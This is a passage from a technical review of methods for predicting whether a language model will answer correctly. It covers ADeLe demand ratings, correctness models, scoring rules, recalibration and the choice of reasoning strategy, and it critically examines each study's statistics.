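Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the embedding with ratings of difficulty that have the same meaning in every subject. Their method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It rates each question on 18 scales:

- Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, including attention, comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds.
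- Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and volume is how much work it involves.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. A question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people from the general population would almost always include someone who could answer it, which means that about three people in 1,000 could. It is at level 4 if that takes a group of 10,000, or about three people in 10,000. For example, one question about a 58-year-old man is rated 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

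GPT-4o assigned the ratings. For each scale, it read a rubric with examples of every level, reasoned about the question and gave a number. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model they trained a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. Its inputs were each question's 18 ratings and its "unguessability", which is low for multiple-choice questions with few options. A forest can learn interactions between inputs that the formula at the start of this section would miss. For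 example, a model might handle hard logic or specialist knowledge separately but fail when a question requires both.

They compared this assessor with two others. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, fine-tuned to read the question and predict success. There were three tests. On familiar tasks, the training data included other questions from the same tasks. For the other two tests, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The table gives AUROC followed by ECE, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

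| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, random forest | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Word embeddings, random forest | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the ratings did, though its probabilities were less accurate. The ratings had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the embeddings became useless. The embedding assessor for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.40 there, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

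A result below chance may come from how the test is set up. Withholding a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining training data, and withholding an easy one lowers it. An assessor that has learned nothing applicable to the new questions will predict roughly that average, so it gives hard questions slightly higher forecasts than easy ones. This lowers an AUROC computed over all the withheld benchmarks together. The word embeddings were also an old, weak type, and the OpenAI embeddings that Pacchiardi and colleagues preferred might have done better.

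The results on familiar tasks should also be compared with a stronger baseline. Zhou and colleagues compare their assessors with a single average success rate, which has an AUROC of 0.5. Forecasting each task's own average success rate would do better. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one task and 50% on another, with the same number of questions in each. Forecasting 0.9 for every question in the first and 0.5 for every question in the second gives an overall AUROC of 0.74, although it doesn't distinguish between questions within the same task. Some of the assessors' 0.84 on familiar tasks could therefore come from telling tasks apart. This objection is weaker for new tasks and benchmarks, because the log contains no success rates for them.

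AUROC was lower on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, with the largest drops for reasoning models. It fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to gaps in their 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and contain few questions too hard for the best models.

#### The cost of the ratings

Once the ratings exist, training the forest for one model took four seconds on a laptop. The embedding forest took 160 seconds, and the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a single graphics processor. But each new question needs 18 ratings, each with up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas most of the target models were limited to 2,000 tokens per answer. Forecasting success on a short question can therefore take more computation than answering it. Zhou and colleagues found that six well-chosen scales predicted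 success almost as well as all of them, which would cut the computation for ratings by about two thirds.

Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone also accounted for much of the predictive power. A developer could start with these, because the number of answer options and the length of the task are easy to measure without a language model.

#### The published version and later work

Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists the study as published in the April 2026 issue of *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives as its main result an accuracy of about 88% in predicting success for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If this is the share of correct predictions, the baseline is about 70%, because those two models answered 71% and 68% of the questions correctly in the preprint, and always predicting success would be right equally often.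 But 88% is also close to the preprint's AUROCs for the two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, so the summary may be describing AUROC as accuracy.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) trains further assessors on ADeLe ratings. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) revises the scales, setting the levels from recorded human success rates that a language model adjusts to represent the world population. The levels would then be based on data about how many people can answer a question, rather than on ADeLe's rule of thumb.

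### Adding the answer

A correctness model estimates the probability that an answer is right, usually after reading it. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained such models on the records of several target models at once. They collected free-form answers to MMLU questions from eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A judge model with access to the answer key marked each response right or wrong.

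Each training example names the target model, shows the question and the model's full response, asks whether the response is correct, and ends with the correct verdict, "yes" or "no". The training loss counts only that last word, so the correctness model learns to judge the response without learning to imitate it. To make a forecast, software leaves out the last word and reads off the probability of "yes". The format is the same as for P(True), but with added training on graded outcomes.

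The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two ways. A specific correctness model learned from about 10,000 graded answers by one target model. The general correctness model learned from the combined answers of all eight, which is about eight times as much data. Both went through their data once. The table shows results on MMLU questions absent from training:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | ECE | Gemma 3 27B: AUROC | ECE |
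|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Trained on the target model alone | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Trained on eight models | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

Training on a single model's outcomes removed most of the calibration error and improved the ranking. Training on the outcomes of eight models improved the ranking further for all eight, by 0.041 on average. This general model also worked for models outside its training data. On answers from Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a correctness model trained on Phi-3-mini's outcomes. On answers from Qwen3-32B, it matched the correctness model trained on Qwen3-32B's outcomes.

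A system can withhold the answers predicted most likely to be wrong until only 5% of those it gives are wrong. At that error rate, the general model let the system give 10.8% more answers from Llama 3 70B than the specific model did, and 30% more than Llama's own P(True) did.

The P(True) baseline of 0.807 in the main comparison probably comes from Qwen3-8B judging Llama's answers. In another test without training, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.819 on those answers, while Llama had 0.717 when judging its own. The improvement over Llama's own raw confidence is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

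The advantage of training on eight models' answers rather than one model's, however, partly reflects the amount of training. When Xiao and colleagues trained both correctness models until they stopped improving, the specific model's AUROC for Llama rose to 0.894, slightly above the 0.890 in the table, and the general model's rose to 0.912. The other seven models' answers therefore still added about 0.02.

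The method also works on tasks other than exam questions. On Spider, a test in which models translate requests into database queries, the general model had an AUROC of 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.901 for the specific model and 0.891 for P(True). Calibration improved more, with ECE falling from 0.352 for P(True) to 0.023.

#### Which parts of the input matter

To find out where the predictive power comes from, Xiao and colleagues trained versions with less input. The smallest version sees only the question and estimates P(correct given question), which makes it an assessor. The next also sees the letter of the chosen option, and the full version sees the whole response. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

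| Input | Trained on one model | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

With only the question, a correctness model can learn which kinds of question the target model gets wrong. Training on eight models helps because language models tend to get the same questions wrong. Including the answer letter adds about 0.07, and then including the full response adds less. With the letter, the correctness model can use its own knowledge to judge whether that option is right.

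Xiao and colleagues attribute the last gain to phrasing, since "I believe the answer is 4" signals less certainty than "4". But a full response also contains the target model's reasoning, which was often longer than 1,000 tokens for mathematics questions. The gain could also come from the correctness model detecting errors in that reasoning, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

All six versions had an ECE of 0.034 or less. The probabilities were accurate on average even when based on the question alone, and adding the answer made it possible to tell successes from failures.

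#### The name of the target model

The general model learns from eight models with different strengths, so naming the answering model in the prompt could matter. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the version that receives only the answer letter, because the style of a full response might reveal which model wrote it. Without the name, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, and ECE stayed at 0.034. The share of answers that the correctness model classified correctly fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. Its AUROC without names was still higher than the 0.810 of the version trained on Llama alone.

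Most of the predictive power on MMLU therefore comes from judging the answer, which doesn't require knowing which model gave it. The model's name may matter more for a forecast from the question alone, where nothing else in the input identifies the model. It may also matter more on questions that the correctness model cannot answer itself.

#### Using past outcomes without fine-tuning

A developer who cannot fine-tune a model can put past outcomes in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five logged examples most similar to the current one, showed them with their grades to a model that had not been fine-tuned, and asked it for the percentage chance that the current answer was correct. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama's answers, the examples raised AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 and lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.103. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, they lowered AUROC from 0.805 to 0.785. Each forecast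 took about 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.125 for the fine-tuned model, and judging the 3,511 test answers took longer than training a specific correctness model.

### Choosing the training loss

The training loss is the penalty that the self-model learns to minimise. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, the usual choice is cross-entropy, or log loss. With forecast p and outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

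loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose questions of some type have a true success rate of q. If the self-model forecasts p for all of them, its average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so the self-model does best by forecasting the true rate. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The Brier score is also proper, because its average is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², whose derivative is 2(p − q), which is zero at p = q.

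Absolute error lacks this property. Its average is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. When q is above one half, the line slopes down, so the average error is lowest at p = 1. A self-model trained on absolute error would therefore forecast certain success for questions that the target model gets right 70% of the time.

Log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. When a wrong forecast rises from 0.9 to 0.999, its log loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, but its squared error rises only from 0.81 to about 1.0. Log loss therefore strongly discourages false certainty. It is also more sensitive to grading errors, because a single right answer marked as wrong can produce a very large penalty. If the grades are unreliable, training on the Brier score is safer.

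A proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice. Xiao and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of examples that the model processes between updates of its weights, while keeping cross-entropy as the loss:

| Batch size | Share classified correctly | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 0.146 |
| 4 | 79.8% | 0.066 |
| 16 | 79.2% | 0.025 |
| 128 | 75.0% | 0.102 |

Training on 10,000 examples takes 10,000 updates at a batch size of 1 but fewer than 80 at a batch size of 128. The middle setting gave the best calibration, but the smallest gave the best classification. Recalibrating after training can avoid some of this trade-off. It brought ECE down to 0.010 at a batch size of 4, compared with 0.022 at a batch size of 16.

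The best loss for training can also differ from the measure a developer cares about. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) trained assessors to predict one error measure and then converted the predictions into another. The assessors forecast numerical scores, such as the squared error of an estimate of a household's energy use. Predicting a logistic error, which levels off for very large mistakes, and then converting it often gave better forecasts of absolute or squared error than predicting those directly. For classifiers that output probabilities, predicting the logarithmic score helped forecast the quadratic score.

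These experiments used tabular data and no language models. They also have little bearing on p, because an outcome of 0 or 1 leaves nothing to convert. They are more relevant to self-model outputs that can take extreme values, such as latency.

### Why ranking carries over better than calibration

Xiao and colleagues tested the general correctness model, trained only on MMLU, on answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options:

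| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Trained on TriviaQA, one target model | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU, eight target models | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The model ranked trivia answers as well as a model trained specifically on them, but its probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average. Recalibrating with about 700 graded answers removed most of that error.

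AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so raising or lowering them all without changing their order affects calibration but not AUROC.

Moving to a new domain often requires just such a change. Suppose that a self-model learned in a domain where the target model succeeds 80% of the time, and that the success rate in the new domain is 50%. If typical successes and typical failures otherwise look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of success were 4 to 1 and are now 1 to 1, so every forecast's odds need to be divided by 4:

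| Original forecast | Correct forecast in the new domain |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |

The order is unchanged, but the original forecasts are too high by 12 to 30 percentage points. In terms of log-odds, the whole correction is a single number subtracted from each forecast. A slightly more general version also corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious:

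new log-odds = a × old log-odds + c

A few hundred outcomes are enough to estimate a and c. Learning a new ranking would take far more data, because it requires relearning how every feature relates to success.

Recalibration is less useful when a self-model is already well calibrated. Xiao and colleagues tried seven methods on correctness models trained and tested on TriviaQA. The best method lowered ECE by 0.003 on average, while Platt scaling, a widely used method similar to the formula above, raised it by 0.013. A developer should therefore recalibrate on one part of the new data and check on another part whether the forecasts have improved.

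An assessor can become less accurate at ranking questions by their chance of success when it is applied to new tasks. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.75 on new benchmarks, although its ECE stayed below 0.04. That low ECE may hide larger errors on individual benchmarks, because forecasts that were too high on some and too low on others would partly cancel in an ECE computed over all of them.

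A ranking carries over to a new domain if the inputs relate to success in the same way in both domains. A correctness model that can answer a trivia question can judge a response to it, even if all its training questions came from exams. Learning that the target model is weak at organic chemistry doesn't help predict its success on trivia. This would explain why the correctness model kept its AUROC while the embedding assessor lost all its ranking ability. But MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, so moving from MMLU to long proofs would be a harder test.

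A correctness model trained on both MMLU and TriviaQA ranked Llama's answers slightly better on each dataset than models trained on only one. However, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.046, compared with 0.029 for the model trained only on TriviaQA, so it still needed recalibration.

### Choosing the inputs

The choice of forecasting method depends first on when the forecast is needed. If it is used to decide whether the assistant should reason at length, or attempt the task at all, it has to be based on the question alone. For Llama on MMLU, this gives an AUROC of at most 0.74 to 0.78, compared with up to 0.89 once the response is available. If an attempt takes little compute and a wrong answer would do serious harm, letting the model answer and then judging the result is usually better.

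The best method for forecasting success before the model answers depends on how closely future questions will resemble those in the log. If they are similar, an embedding with a simple classifier takes little compute and is only slightly worse than the alternatives. A fine-tuned reader can improve the ranking if there are enough outcomes to train it. For new kinds of task, the evidence favours demand ratings. Producing these ratings can take more compute than a short answer, so they are most useful for long tasks, such as an hour of work by an agent, where a failed attempt wastes far more compute than the 18 ratings use.

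These studies trained on between about 2,200 and 23,000 questions per model, so they are a poor guide to what can be learned from a log of 300 records. With so few records, it is sensible to start with the cell's success rate and one or two measured features, such as length and the number of answer options. If there are results from other models on a shared set of questions, as in the OpenEval archive, the generic assessor needs only about 100 answers from the new model.

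For forecasts made after the model has answered, a fine-tuned correctness model is the strongest of these options, and it adds only about an eighth of a second per answer. Including outcomes from other models helps most when the target model's own log is short. A team that cannot fine-tune can instead show a strong model similar past cases, as long as the team recalibrates the percentages the model returns.

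A system can also use both kinds of forecast. In the contract example, it could use the page count and the number of cross-references to send the hundred-page agreement straight to a lawyer. The assistant would answer the question about the one-page agreement, and a correctness model would evaluate the answer before the user sees it.

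## Predicting success under each reasoning strategy

An assessor that reads only the question gives the same forecast however the assistant goes on to answer. To choose between a direct answer and long reasoning, the assistant needs a forecast for each. The quantity to estimate is

P(success | question, strategy, model, settings)

The settings include the prompt template, the sampling temperature and the token limit. In a deployed system the model and settings usually stay the same for a while, so the self-model estimates one probability per strategy for each question. If the system can use several models, the strategy can include the choice of model. *CONCUR* (2025) defines a strategy as a model together with a decoding method, and trains one predictor for accuracy and another for the computation required.

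A developer can train a single predictor that takes the strategy as an input. For example, the probe in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) takes an embedding of the question and a description of the strategy, such as the number of answers the model will sample. A developer can instead train a separate predictor for each strategy, which makes it possible to add a strategy without retraining the existing predictors.

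### Assigned and followed strategies

A log can record either the strategy the system told the model to use, such as "reason at length", or the strategy the model used, which someone has to work out from the finished text. The two often differ. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts for four ways of solving logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. One prompt told the model to assume that a character is truthful and follow the consequences until they contradict each other. Another told it to merge several statements into a single conclusion. The researchers read 100 answers per prompt. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, followed the first instruction in 99% of its answers and the second in 55%. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed the second in only 32%.

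A pre-answer forecast has to use the assigned strategy, because nobody knows which strategy the model will follow until it has finished. The assigned strategy is also the only one the system controls. If a prompt produces the intended reasoning half the time, its success rate averages over answers with and without that reasoning, and that average is the rate to expect when the system uses the prompt again. Post-answer forecasts can still group answers by features of the finished reasoning.

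### Why ordinary logs mislead

Most systems don't assign strategies at random. They use long reasoning or tools where a question looks hard, and this can make a helpful strategy look harmful. In an invented log of 2,000 questions, long reasoning raises the success rate on easy and hard questions alike:

| | Direct answer | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy questions | 810 of 900 right (90%) | 95 of 100 right (95%) |
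| 1,000 hard questions | 60 of 200 right (30%) | 400 of 800 right (50%) |
| **All questions** | **870 of 1,100 right (79%)** | **495 of 900 right (55%)** |

In the totals, long reasoning is 24 percentage points less accurate than direct answers. But if the assistant had used one strategy for every question, it would have got 60% right with direct answers and 72.5% with long reasoning. A self-model trained on the totals would therefore recommend the worse strategy. Adding each question's difficulty as an input corrects the error only if the log records whatever led the system to choose long reasoning.

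Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, found this kind of selection in agents that operate desktop software. The agents could click on what they saw in a screenshot or call a text tool, for example to set the value of a spreadsheet cell. On word-processing tasks, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model succeeded 42% of the time when it called a tool and 82% of the time when it didn't. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the model calling tools on the harder tasks and passing wrong arguments to the more complicated tools. The two rates imply an overall success rate of about 61%, but the study's main results give 45% for these tasks, so the researchers probably counted successes differently in the two places.

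The difference was much smaller when the researchers controlled whether the model had tools. With tools switched off, the model succeeded on 51% of the same word-processing tasks, compared with 45% with tools available. Across all 309 tasks in the benchmark, with five runs each, access to tools raised the reasoning model's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered that of the non-reasoning version of the same model from 25.4% to 19.5%. The effect of a strategy therefore has to be measured for each target model.

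Fan and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task with and without a tool call. Attempts with a call succeeded 3.1 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Collecting outcomes that allow a comparison

The most reliable remedy is to run the same questions under every strategy. Difficulty is then equal by design, and the log also shows on which questions the strategies disagree. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed as well. If the strategies disagree on a share D of questions and their success rates differ by δ, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

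n = 7.84 × (D − δ²) / δ²

questions. For the two contract strategies, if they disagree on 6% of questions, about 1,170 questions run under both are enough, instead of about 5,000 separate ones for each.

Running every request several times takes a lot of compute, especially with agents. A live system can instead choose the strategy at random for some requests and record the probability with which it chose. Each outcome then gets a weight of one divided by that probability. Suppose the system in the invented log had chosen strategies at random, giving long reasoning to 10% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones. Each easy success with long reasoning would count 10 times and each hard one 1.25 times, for a weighted total of 950 + 500 successes in 2,000 questions, or 72.5%. The same calculation gives 60% for direct answers, and both estimates match the true rates.

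Without such randomness, a system that learns from its own choices may stop trying the alternatives. In *RouterWorld* (2026), several routers (programs that choose which model handles a request) settled on a single model when they saw only the outcomes of their own choices. This was reasonable there because that model was the best planner and needed fewer steps. But a router that stops trying other models can't detect when its choice is no longer the best.

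### How much a choice can gain

Take 100 questions that a model has attempted under two strategies:

| | Second strategy right | Second strategy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First strategy right** | 55 | 15 |
| **First strategy wrong** | 15 | 15 |

Each of the two strategies gets 70 questions right. Both are right on 55, so the choice between them matters only on the 30 where just one is right. A system that chooses correctly on a share q of those 30 gets 55 + 30q right. That is 85 if it always chooses correctly, 75 if it does so two thirds of the time, and 70 if it chooses at random.

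The target is harder to beat when one strategy is better overall. If the first strategy alone solves 20 of the 30 disputed questions and the second alone solves 10, using the first every time gets 75 right. To improve on that, a forecaster has to pick the right strategy for more than two thirds of the disputed questions.

### Why an accurate forecast may not help with the choice

Two hypothetical forecasters predict whether each strategy will succeed on the original 100 questions. The difficulty forecaster has information only about how many of the two strategies solve each question. It gives both strategies a forecast of 1 if both solve it, 0 if neither does and 0.5 if only one does. The preference forecaster has no information about difficulty. It picks a favourite strategy for each question and gives the favourite a forecast of 0.75 and the other strategy 0.65. When only one strategy solves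 the question, the favourite is the right one two thirds of the time.

| | Difficulty forecaster | Preference forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for each strategy | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.208 |
| Questions right after choosing | 70 | 75 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The difficulty forecaster is far better by every usual measure, but it can't help choose between the two strategies because it always gives them the same forecast. The choice depends on the difference between the forecasts, and a forecaster can predict success very well from factors that affect all strategies equally.

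The size of the forecast errors can similarly be a poor guide to whether the forecasts select the better strategy. If two strategies' true probabilities of success are 0.72 and 0.70, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.72 are each off by only 0.02 but select the wrong strategy, while forecasts of 0.52 and 0.50 are each off by 0.20 but select the right one. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) uses this argument to support training a router directly on the results of its choices.

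The form of the predictor matters too. A logistic regression that simply adds a term for the strategy,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + v(strategy)

always ranks the strategies in the same order, because v is the same for every question. To learn that tools help with arithmetic and hinder proofs, it needs inputs that combine features of the question with the strategy. Separate predictors for each strategy, or a forest of decision trees, can also learn this.

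The additive formula is still useful when one strategy is better but costs more. Suppose long reasoning adds 2 to the log-odds of every question:

| Question | Direct answer | Long reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Moderately hard | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Very hard | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The expensive strategy improves accuracy most on questions of medium difficulty, so sending it the hardest questions wastes much of the money. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* by sending one fifth of the questions to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Overall accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher when that fifth came from just below the hardest questions than when it consisted of the hardest questions.

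Commercial routers have done badly at this kind of choice. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings on a mix of mathematics, programming, office work and other tasks. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and one scored more than 10 points lower. The researchers' own router sent harder questions to the stronger model, but it was also no more accurate than random choice.

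One reason is that routers mostly learn which model is best overall. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that they pick the top-ranked model far more often than the others even on hard questions, where correct answers are spread more evenly across models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a related failure documented by Lai and Ye. When two options have almost equal forecasts, small errors can determine which one the router picks, and as the budget grows these errors increasingly lead it to the most expensive model. These results concern choices between models, but a single model's strategies can also have nearly equal forecasts.

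### How much of the possible gain is luck

Perfect choice got 85 of the 100 questions right in the example, but it may be impossible for any forecaster to match that. Suppose the two strategies are really two runs of the same one, and the model always solves 40 of the questions and has an even chance on each of the other 60. On average, both runs solve 55, each run alone solves 15 and neither solves 15, as in the table. The gap between 70 and 85 is then due entirely to chance, and no forecaster could predict from the questions which run will succeed.

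This complicates the results of Zhang and colleagues. On the truth-teller puzzles, Phi-4 scored between 45% and 49% with each of the four strategy prompts, while at least one of the four answers was right for 83% of the puzzles. They interpret the gap as room to improve by choosing a strategy for each puzzle. But four independent attempts with those success rates would include a right answer 92% of the time, so chance alone could produce a gap of this size. They do not report a comparison with four runs of a single prompt, which would help show whether the choice of strategy matters.

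They showed that a system can recover part of the gap by running all four prompts and choosing among the finished answers. A majority vote, with ties broken by token probability, got 57% of the questions right. This method requires four answers per question. Voting among repeated runs of one prompt also tends to raise accuracy.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured the effect of luck for five versions of a vision-language model trained with different random seeds. Choosing perfectly among the five gave an estimated advantage of 0.113, but sampling noise alone reproduced 0.096 of it. In a control where they built in predictable differences between models, a router recovered about half of the possible gain. They recommend testing stored answers for such differences before training a router.

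Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the noise. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions to 14 models twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the graded outcomes changed. Even when Lee counted an answer as correct only if it was right in both runs, there were 29 questions that the best single model missed and some other model got right, so luck did not explain all the differences between models.

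Simply assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of those 29. Lee chose and tested the assignments on the same questions, which makes the share look better than it would on new ones. Even so, a table of success rates by task class and strategy may capture most of the available gain, and a self-model that forecasts success on individual questions should have to beat it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that a question can have a right option even when nothing visible beforehand identifies it.

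### Forecasting which hint will help

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, estimated success for individual pairs of problem and strategy. Their strategies are short hints about method, such as "use coordinates" or "split the problem into cases". They distinguish a strategy's usage, which is how often it appears in successful solutions, from its executability, which is the probability that a particular model solves the problem when given the strategy as a hint.

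The data came from 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. A language model usually extracted three to five strategies from each solution, and software sorted them into 30 types. The researchers then gave the target model a problem with one strategy as a hint, keeping the prompt and settings fixed, and graded its answers. They usually ran three trials for each problem-strategy pair and estimated the success rate with the Beta-binomial formula and a Beta(1, 1) prior.

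With three trials, the only possible estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which is coarse for a single pair. On a sample of pairs, the rankings from three and 20 trials had a correlation of 0.89, and 7% of pairs switched between the helpful and unhelpful groups when 20 trials were used instead of three. Using 20 trials raised final accuracy by only 0.36 percentage points.

Frequent strategies were often not the most helpful. Hints to split a problem into cases or set up coordinates tended to work better when they came from a model's solution. Hints to use similar triangles or prime factorisation worked better when they came from a person's solution, although models seldom used these strategies. Copying the most common strategies in successful solutions would therefore produce some poor hints.

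Liang and colleagues trained a logistic regression with log loss on the individual trials to forecast success on new problem-hint pairs. Its inputs include the similarity in meaning between problem and hint, their closeness in a network that links problems to strategies and categories, and the source of the hint. These inputs describe the pair, so the ranking of hints can change from one problem to the next. After a final calibration step, the system adds up to five hints with the highest forecasts to the prompt.

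The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on held-out problems from the same collection and on two competition sets. Tree-of-Thoughts explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising ones.

| Method | Held-out problems | AIME 2025 | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 67.4% | 70.7% | 11.0% |
| Hints from models' solutions | 68.2% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Hints from people's solutions | 69.4% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
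| Hints chosen by forecast | 70.2% | 74.7% | 14.7% |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | 69.6% | 75.0% | 15.9% |

Most of the gain on the held-out problems came from having any hints. Choosing them by forecast added 0.8 points to the result for people's hints. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained more from the choice, rising from 66.0% to 68.6% on the held-out problems. The AIME 2025 column is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so a two-point difference over five runs is three more correct answers out of 150.

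The savings compared with Tree-of-Thoughts are clearer. Averaged over the three sets, solving with the chosen hints took about 14,100 tokens and 8.1 seconds per problem, while Tree-of-Thoughts took 35,700 tokens and 27.8 seconds. Solving without help also took more tokens than solving with the hints, at 16,300. However, collecting the log takes a lot of computation. Each training problem requires 18 to 30 attempts, because it has two solutions, with three to five strategies in each and three trials per strategy. The 6.4 hours of GPU time that the paper reports for preparation probably don't include these attempts.

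Liang and colleagues report no AUROC or Brier score for the predictor, so the accuracy gains are the only evidence about its forecasts. The trials tested one hint at a time, whereas the final prompt contains up to five. This matters because hints can work in combination, as in the paper's opening example, a problem the model solves only when given two hints together. An earlier training stage takes its negative examples from pairs with an estimated rate of at most 0.1, but three trials with this prior cannot produce an estimate below 0.2, so that setting cannot be right as described.

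### Reading the forecast from activations before the answer

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a probe to forecast the target model's success from its internal activations after it had read the question but before it generated its first token. At that point, every layer holds a list of numbers for each position in the prompt. The probe takes the list from one layer, at one of the last few positions, and converts a weighted sum of its numbers into a probability of success. The researchers chose the layer and position on validation questions and then calibrated the probabilities.

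GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. For each setting, the researchers sampled five answers per question, took a majority vote and trained a separate probe to predict whether the vote would be right. The headline result is that average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy on the MATH competition problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The individual test sets tell a more mixed story:

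| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High | Failures at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | about 400 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | about 70 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 2 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | about 480 |

AIME accounts for more than four fifths of the fall in the average. At high effort the model failed on only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC for that setting depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. On MATH, the largest set, AUROC did not fall. The best evidence for a real decline comes from AMC, a set of school competition problems with hundreds of failures at every setting.

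#### What may cause the fall

The decline on AMC is partly because the outcomes become harder to predict. A simple classifier based on the words in the question also got worse, from 0.69 at low effort to 0.63 at high effort. The words are the same at every setting, so only the outcomes can have changed. Long reasoning probably solves many of the questions that looked hard from the start, and the remaining failures depend more on mistakes made during reasoning. A probe that reads the model before it starts reasoning has no information about those mistakes.

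The high-effort probe also has fewer failures to learn from. Of the 640 AMC training questions, the model failed about 250 at low effort and about 100 at high effort. A developer could test this explanation by training the low-effort probe on only 100 failures and measuring how much its AUROC drops.

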